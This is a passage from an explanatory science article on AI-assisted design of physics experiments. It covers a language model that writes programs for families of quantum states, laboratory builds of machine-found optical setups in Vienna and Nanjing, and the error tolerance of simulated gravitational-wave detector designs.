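In the path-identity work, people had to generalise from one design to many. Arlt, Duan and colleagues gave this task to a language model in *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models* (2024; published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2026). The model writes a short Python program with an adjustable number N, and each value of N gives the blueprint for an experiment of a different size.

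The GHZ family shows why a program can be easier to understand than a single design. For any even number of photons, one can use this rule:

- Put a source in mode 0 between paths 1 and 2, another between 3 and 4, and so on.
- Put a source in mode 1 between paths 2 and 3, another between 4 and 5, and so on, with the final one joining the last path to the first.

The sources form a ring. The only two ways to give every path exactly one photon are to choose all the sources in mode 0 or all those in mode 1, so the result is always a GHZ state. This proof covers rings of 4, 40 or 400 photons, although simulating the largest would be impractical.

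#### Training and targets

Calculating the states a program produces is much easier than finding a program that produces a given family of states. Arlt and colleagues therefore created training data by generating random programs, running each for three values of N, and recording the resulting states. Generating the 56 million examples took about 50,000 processor-hours. They then trained a model with about 133 million parameters to predict the program from the three states.

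They tested it on 20 families of quantum states that physicists had already found interesting. People had worked out general rules for four of them, but nobody knew whether rules existed for the other 16 with the available sources and photons.

The model received the first three states in each family, which had four, six and eight photons. It generated between 800 and 2,500 programs in four hours. The researchers ran these programs and calculated the fidelity of the resulting states, including states of the next two sizes, which were not in the input.

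| Best program for each family | Families | Families with a previously known rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at all five sizes | 6 | 4 |
| Correct only for the three states given | 6 | 0 |
| Correct only for the first two | 4 | 0 |
| Correct only for the first | 4 | 0 |

The model recovered all four known rules and found two new ones among the 16 open cases. One new rule produces states related to the Majumdar–Ghosh model of magnetism. The other produces "spin-½" states, in which no two neighbouring photons are both in mode 1. Such states occur in experiments with highly excited atoms, where one excited atom prevents its neighbours from becoming excited, but physicists had not known a general way to make them with photons.

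#### Why every program needs checking

The spin-½ family also shows how a program can fit the examples and still be wrong. The first three states contain 5, 8 and 13 terms, and the fourth contains 21, because each number is the sum of the previous two. But the first three numbers also fit a pattern in which the difference grows by two each time, which would make the fourth number 20.

Six families failed in this way. For one, Dyck 1, the best program was correct for the three given states but left out terms in larger ones. Its setups also contained crystals that contributed nothing, which people would still have had to remove. The eight families that failed earlier may have been too difficult for the model, or there may be no general rule that works with the available photons and sources.

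In *Meta-design*, a report for Physics World, Gragera Garcés (2026) notes that the model doesn't verify its own programs, so researchers have to check the fidelity of the states. A program that passes at all five sizes could still fail at the sixth. Because the code is readable, people can look for a proof that covers every size, as in the GHZ example.

In the University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* (2026), Krenn said that understanding earlier AI solutions often took days or weeks, "if we understood them at all". PyTheus produces abstract graphs that are far from a physical layout, so *A Modular PyTheus Quantum Network Interpreter* (2025) presents software for analysing and visualising them. *From Machine-Discovered Graphs to Analytic NOON State Families* (2026) uses machine-found graphs to derive general formulas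 for NOON states, in which N photons are all in one path or all in another.

Language models can also suggest what to search for. In *Automated discovery of high-dimensional multipartite entanglement with photons that never interacted*, Arlt, Krenn and Gu used research directions from AI-Mandel, a system of language-model agents that proposes ideas and passes them to PyTheus. The human authors then interpreted the designs, checked the mechanism and developed it into general families.

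### Does anyone need to understand the setup?

Some physicists worry that AI will produce results that nobody can learn from. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) calls this the "Deep Thought conundrum", after the computer in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, whose answer to the ultimate question is 42. In *AI's black box problem*, Malone (2026) asks what happens if AI gives answers that people can't or don't understand. The question already applies to the gravitational-wave designs. Hanks reports in The Debrief that many of their tricks remain somewhat baffling.

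An experiment can work even if no one can explain it. When Arlt first used PyTheus to look for a way of entangling photons that had never interacted, the result looked nothing like the standard design from 1993. Krenn told Quanta that he "was convinced that it must be wrong". A separate mathematical analysis showed that the design would work, and a laboratory experiment later confirmed it.

This reply is strongest for small experiments. Researchers can build an unexplained optical setup on a table, measure the quantum state and discard the setup if it fails. They can't do the same with a detector with kilometre-long arms, because they would have to pay for it before they could test it. They could simulate it more thoroughly, but if the simulator leaves out an important effect, running it more won't reveal the error. If they can explain how the detector works, they can also check whether the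 mechanism would still work despite effects that the simulator ignores.

Physicists also learn little about different designs from a successful test. Measuring the ten-dimensional state would have confirmed MELVIN's solution, but physicists would not have learned from it how to build the three-layer experiment. Explanations can be wrong too, as the six-photon proposal shows, so physicists still need to test any setup they base on one.

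Researchers also disagree about how much credit the programs deserve for the ideas. Eric Cavalcanti of Griffith University told Scientific American in 2021 that such algorithms were still far from having truly new ideas, even if their solutions looked creative. Aephraim Steinberg of the University of Toronto said that, to his knowledge, nobody had thought of the generalisation behind MELVIN's solution in the decades since the original experiments. Both views fit the history of path identity, since people recognised the principle in a setup that they had missed and MELVIN had produced.

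Klimesch and Krenn argue that understanding and using unconventional designs for gravitational-wave detectors will require new tools for interpretation and analysis. Krenn and colleagues analysed three of the detectors in the Zoo in detail, and the dozens that remain could contain other useful ideas.

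## From simulated design to laboratory

Computer-designed experiments have reached the laboratory mainly in quantum optics. Krenn and colleagues filled MELVIN's toolbox with parts that a laboratory can easily set up, and most such experiments fit on an optical table. The results described above for gravitational-wave detectors, super-resolution microscopes and particle detectors all come from simulations.

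### Three entangled photons in Vienna

In *Experimental GHZ Entanglement beyond Qubits* (2017), Erhard, Malik and colleagues built a mirror-image version of MELVIN's setup for the state |000⟩ + |111⟩ + |222⟩. MELVIN had chosen the parts that follow the two crystals, and their order. The mirror-image version raises the twist in path A by 2 instead of lowering it.

They also chose their own hardware for the parity sorter, an interferometer that has to stay precisely aligned. They built it as a double Sagnac interferometer. If a mirror moves in a Sagnac layout, both light paths change equally, which helps the sorter stay aligned. It ran stably for several days.

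In theory, the setup reduces nine combinations of photons to three. One of the six unwanted combinations cancels at the beam splitter, but only if photons from the two crystals are indistinguishable. Small differences in when the crystals emit their photons can give away their origin. Narrow colour filters hide these differences, and the expected fraction of unwanted events that cancel is

V = √(1 + 2r²) / (1 + r²)

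where r is the width of the filters divided by a width that depends on the crystals. The team chose r = 1, for which V is just under 87 per cent, and measured 83.4 per cent.

Filters half as wide would raise V to 98 per cent. But they would also halve the number of pairs from each crystal, and a four-photon event requires a pair from both, so these events would be a quarter as frequent. The team took 378 hours to record 1,652 of them, and would have needed about nine weeks with the narrower filters.

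The final state had a fidelity of 75.2 ± 2.9 per cent. Without full three-dimensional entanglement of all three photons, the fidelity cannot exceed 66.7 per cent, so the result was above that limit by about three standard deviations. The team had first subtracted an estimate of accidental events, which probably raised the fidelity.

Two measured imperfections explain most of the shortfall from 100 per cent. Only a fraction p = 0.878 of the counts were in the expected combinations. The coherence c, which measures how well the three terms remain in superposition, averaged 0.817. For three equally strong terms, a simple estimate is

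F = p(1 + 2c)/3 ≈ 0.77

The three terms were not equally strong, because the crystals produce untwisted pairs more often than twisted ones. The physicists could have made the terms more equal, but they would have collected fewer photons. With the strengths they report, the imbalance alone lowers the fidelity by only about 2 per cent.

Erhard and colleagues also mention laboratory demonstrations of single-photon operations that MELVIN found, citing *High-Dimensional Single-Photon Quantum Gates* (2017) among others. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* describes another example, a cloning experiment.

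### Entangling independent photons in Nanjing

Wang, Hou and colleagues built the PyTheus design that Krenn had at first thought must be wrong (*Entangling independent particles by path identity*, 2024). The standard method, entanglement swapping, starts with two entangled pairs and makes a joint measurement on one photon from each. The PyTheus design needs neither the entangled pairs nor the joint measurement.

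The design uses a ring of four photon-pair sources, like the four-source graph described earlier. Sources 1 and 2 together put a vertically polarised photon (V) into each of four paths. Sources 3 and 4 do the same, except that the photons in paths 1 and 4 are horizontally polarised (H). When each detector registers one photon, nothing reveals which two sources fired, so the state is

(|HH⟩ + |VV⟩)₁₄ |VV⟩₂₃

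The photons in paths 1 and 4 are now entangled, although no source feeds both paths.

PyTheus's design specified which paths each photon source feeds and with which polarisation. The physicists worked out how to build it, and made all four sources from one crystal. They split a laser beam into two parallel beams, sent both through the crystal, and reflected them back for a second pass, so that each pass of each beam acted as one source. A second crystal corrected a sideways shift between photons of different polarisation.

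Wang and colleagues measured a fidelity of 86.8 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for the ideal design. They also carried out a Bell test, which combines four correlations into a number S. If the photons had separate, pre-existing properties, S could not exceed 2, whereas quantum mechanics allows values up to 2√2, or about 2.83. They measured 2.27, with an uncertainty of 0.08.

The strongest correlation was 0.883 when one polariser was horizontal and 0.738 when it was at 45 degrees. For the polariser angles in this test, S should be about √2 times the sum of these two numbers, or 2.29, which agrees with the measured value. The 45-degree measurement depends on a stable phase between the two ways of producing the photons. The team enclosed the apparatus, but the counts still drifted.

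In a second version, the physicists stopped detecting the photon in path 3. This allows unwanted events in which sources 2 and 3 send two photons into path 2. To suppress them, the team reduced the laser power for those two sources. If the emission amplitude of sources 2 and 3 is r times that of the other two, there are about r² unwanted events for every wanted one.

With r at about 0.18, this ratio is 3 per cent, so the calculation allows a fidelity above 90 per cent. The measured fidelity was 61.4 per cent, which is above the 50 per cent needed to show entanglement. Most of the loss must come from effects that the calculation leaves out, possibly including extra photon pairs and imperfect alignment.

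People have also built experiments by generalising an idea from a computer-generated design. Ananthaswamy's 2021 article in Scientific American describes a four-photon experiment on an optical chip by Lan-Tian Feng's team at the University of Science and Technology of China, working with Krenn. The experiment extends the overlapping paths in MELVIN's solution to four sources, so that either all four detectors click or none do, depending on a phase.

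The chip was stable enough for more than 16 hours of measurements. Steinberg said a tabletop version would need about a square metre of precisely aligned optics. If one part drifted by a thousandth of a hair's width, the effect could disappear.

### Gravitational-wave designs and the existing sites

Krenn and colleagues tested their gravitational-wave detectors only in simulation. They call most of the designs candidates for future upgrades, but they don't describe a prototype or an approved plan to build any of them. Quanta Magazine's July 2025 article doesn't mention a prototype or an approved plan either.

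Krenn and colleagues say that most of the designs would not require extreme changes to LIGO's sites or new kilometre-scale vacuum tubes, which matters for cost because the laser light has to travel through a vacuum. But the simplified designs need extra cavities. The broadband detector has a 3-kilometre cavity, which would presumably have to share a tube with one of the arms. The supernova design needs cavities of 700 and 17 metres, and the post-merger design needs a 100-metre cavity.

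Many of the other distances can be as short as the builders like, so several optical parts could share a suspended platform, which would make them easier to control.

The 10-gram mirrors are a harder problem. They sit in very strong light, and mirrors that small don't cool easily by radiating heat. Krenn and colleagues suggest cooling them with light, a method physicists are still developing.

Lengthening the short cavities between these mirrors reduced the mirrors' thermal noise because it allowed wider beams, which average the vibrations over more of the mirror's surface. The team also assumed that the cavities would operate close to the point where light no longer stays between the mirrors. A cavity in another laboratory has run even closer to this point, but alignment gets harder as a cavity approaches it.

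### How accurately the parts must be made

A computer-generated design may specify a mirror's transmission to many decimal places, but a manufacturer can only guarantee a range. Krenn and colleagues tested the three simplified designs by raising or lowering one setting at a time by 1 or 0.1 per cent. For example, the broadband design's corner beam splitter should transmit 4.8 per cent of the light, so a relative error of 1 per cent would change this to about 4.75 or 4.85 per cent.

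After each change, the researchers adjusted the settings that would still be adjustable in a finished detector, such as the laser power, the squeezing and the phases. This made up for most of the errors. A few parts remained very sensitive to errors and would have to be made especially carefully.

In a real detector, every part is slightly off at the same time. The team therefore made 100 versions of each design with random errors at each of three levels, about 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 per cent, and readjusted them in the same way. For the 3-kilometre cavity, these errors are 3 metres, 30 centimetres and 3 centimetres. The designs clearly lost sensitivity, but Krenn and colleagues conclude that they are "not unreasonably sensitive" to such changes.

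The losses are reported on a logarithmic scale, so a change of −0.2 means that the noise is about 1.6 times as high relative to the signal. The detector would then cover only a quarter of the volume of space it would otherwise cover.

The broadband design also relies on filtering the light at the output. In the comparison by Miao and colleagues, errors of one part in 10,000 in the filter's front mirror and frequency offset eliminated the advantage of output filtering. Physicists can correct the frequency offset later but cannot easily change the transmission of a finished mirror. Krenn and colleagues say further studies of optical losses, control and the matching of beams between cavities will be critical.

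Simplifying a design can also reduce its performance. If the twofold loss in the simplified post-merger detector applies across the band, its gain in volume over the tuned Voyager falls from about 69-fold to about ninefold.

### Choosing a more tolerant design

If an optimum is narrow, the design with the best simulated score may be a poor choice for the laboratory. For example, the cavity with two mirrors of reflectivity 0.9 transmits the most light at certain distances between the mirrors. For light with a wavelength of 1,000 nanometres, its signal is steepest when one mirror is 4.8 nanometres from such a position.

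Suppose the experimenters can place the mirror only to within 4 nanometres. The table compares the steepest point with a point slightly farther from the peak.

| Planned distance from the peak | Slope with no error | Slope if 4 nm too close | Slope if 4 nm too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 nm | 6.2 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| 6.0 nm | 5.9 | 4.1 | 3.9 |

Moving the planned position to 6 nanometres reduces the best slope by about 4 per cent but more than doubles the worst one. A search would choose the second position if its objective were the worst result within the allowed error,

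max over θ of [ min over |e| ≤ E of slope(θ + e) ]

where θ is the planned setting, e is the error and E is the largest error expected.

Tolerance can also change which mirrors are best. With a reflectivity of 0.99, the steepest slope is about 65, but it occurs less than half a nanometre from the peak. An error of 4 nanometres could move the mirror past the peak, where the signal changes in the opposite direction. Such an error barely affects the Michelson interferometer, but its slope of 0.45 is far below even the worst value in the table, so the most tolerant structure is not necessarily the best choice.

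Krenn and colleagues suggest that future searches include robustness in the objective. This would take more computing. For example, testing every candidate with 20 different errors would require 20 times as many simulator runs per score, and readjusting the settings after each error would add more.

### Tuning the finished apparatus

Once people have built a structure, they go back to tuning. Some settings are now fixed, such as a mirror's transmission, while others remain adjustable. Write the fixed settings as f, the adjustable ones as a, and the structure that the search chose as s*. The experimenters then look for

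min L(s*, f, a) over a

where L now comes from measurements instead of a simulator. This can correct for small errors in f, as in the tests on the gravitational-wave designs. It can also correct for effects that the simulator left out, if one of the adjustable settings can counteract them.

In Vienna, Erhard and colleagues moved mirrors so that photons from both crystals reached the sorter and the beam splitter at the same time. Every hour, they scanned the position of another mirror to keep the sorter aligned. In Nanjing, Wang and colleagues also used movable mirrors to match arrival times. They then adjusted a phase until measurements of diagonal polarisation gave the same result for both photons as often as possible.

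The final measurement often takes too long to guide these adjustments. The Vienna experiment recorded four-photon events at a rate of between four and five an hour. Experimenters would need about 100 events, or almost a day, to measure that rate to within 10 per cent at a single setting. They can tune much faster using a substitute such as the rate of photon pairs, which was thousands per second. But the settings that produce the most pairs may not produce the best entanglement, so experimenters still have to check the final state.

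If the apparatus still performs worse than predicted, testing individual parts can help find the cause. In Vienna, the 83.4 per cent cancellation at the beam splitter was close to the expected value, so this part was working almost as well as its filters allowed. Physicists can also put the measured values of f back into the simulator and calculate new settings for a. If no settings give a good result, they may have to replace a part or search for another structure.

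### Hopes for electron microscopes and fusion reactors

The future applications that the *Nature* review mentions are expectations rather than results. According to KopalniaWiedzy.pl, Haslinger expects AI to suggest electron microscopy experiments that people would struggle to think of, and hopes that these could lead to new imaging methods.

Electron microscopes can damage delicate samples, so physicists want to learn more from each electron. With N independent electrons, the uncertainty in a measured phase is about 1/√N, so an uncertainty of 0.01 radians takes 10,000 electrons. With ideal entanglement, the uncertainty could fall to about 1/N, and 100 electrons would be enough. Losses and imperfect entanglement would reduce this advantage.

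TU Wien, the technical university in Vienna where Haslinger works, says better microscopes might, for example, let researchers watch atoms on the surface of a battery material as it charges, or proteins as they fold, without breaking them.

News.at's *Österreichische Forscher „pimpen“ Elektronenmikroskop mit Quantencomputer* (2026) reports that researchers from TU Wien and the universities of Vienna, Linz and Innsbruck want to connect electron microscopes to quantum computers. They aim to get more information about sensitive samples from far fewer electrons. A future structure search might combine these kinds of components, but the plan is not an example of a machine-designed microscope.

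KopalniaWiedzy.pl also mentions particle detectors, gravitational-wave detectors and improvements to fusion reactors. Krenn's slides also list quantum-enhanced telescopes, with a paper still to come. Of these, fusion reactors may be the hardest to take from simulation to hardware. Changing the shape of a reactor's magnets or vessel could mean rebuilding much of the machine, whereas the Vienna and Nanjing teams could move mirrors and replace parts when a measurement fell short.
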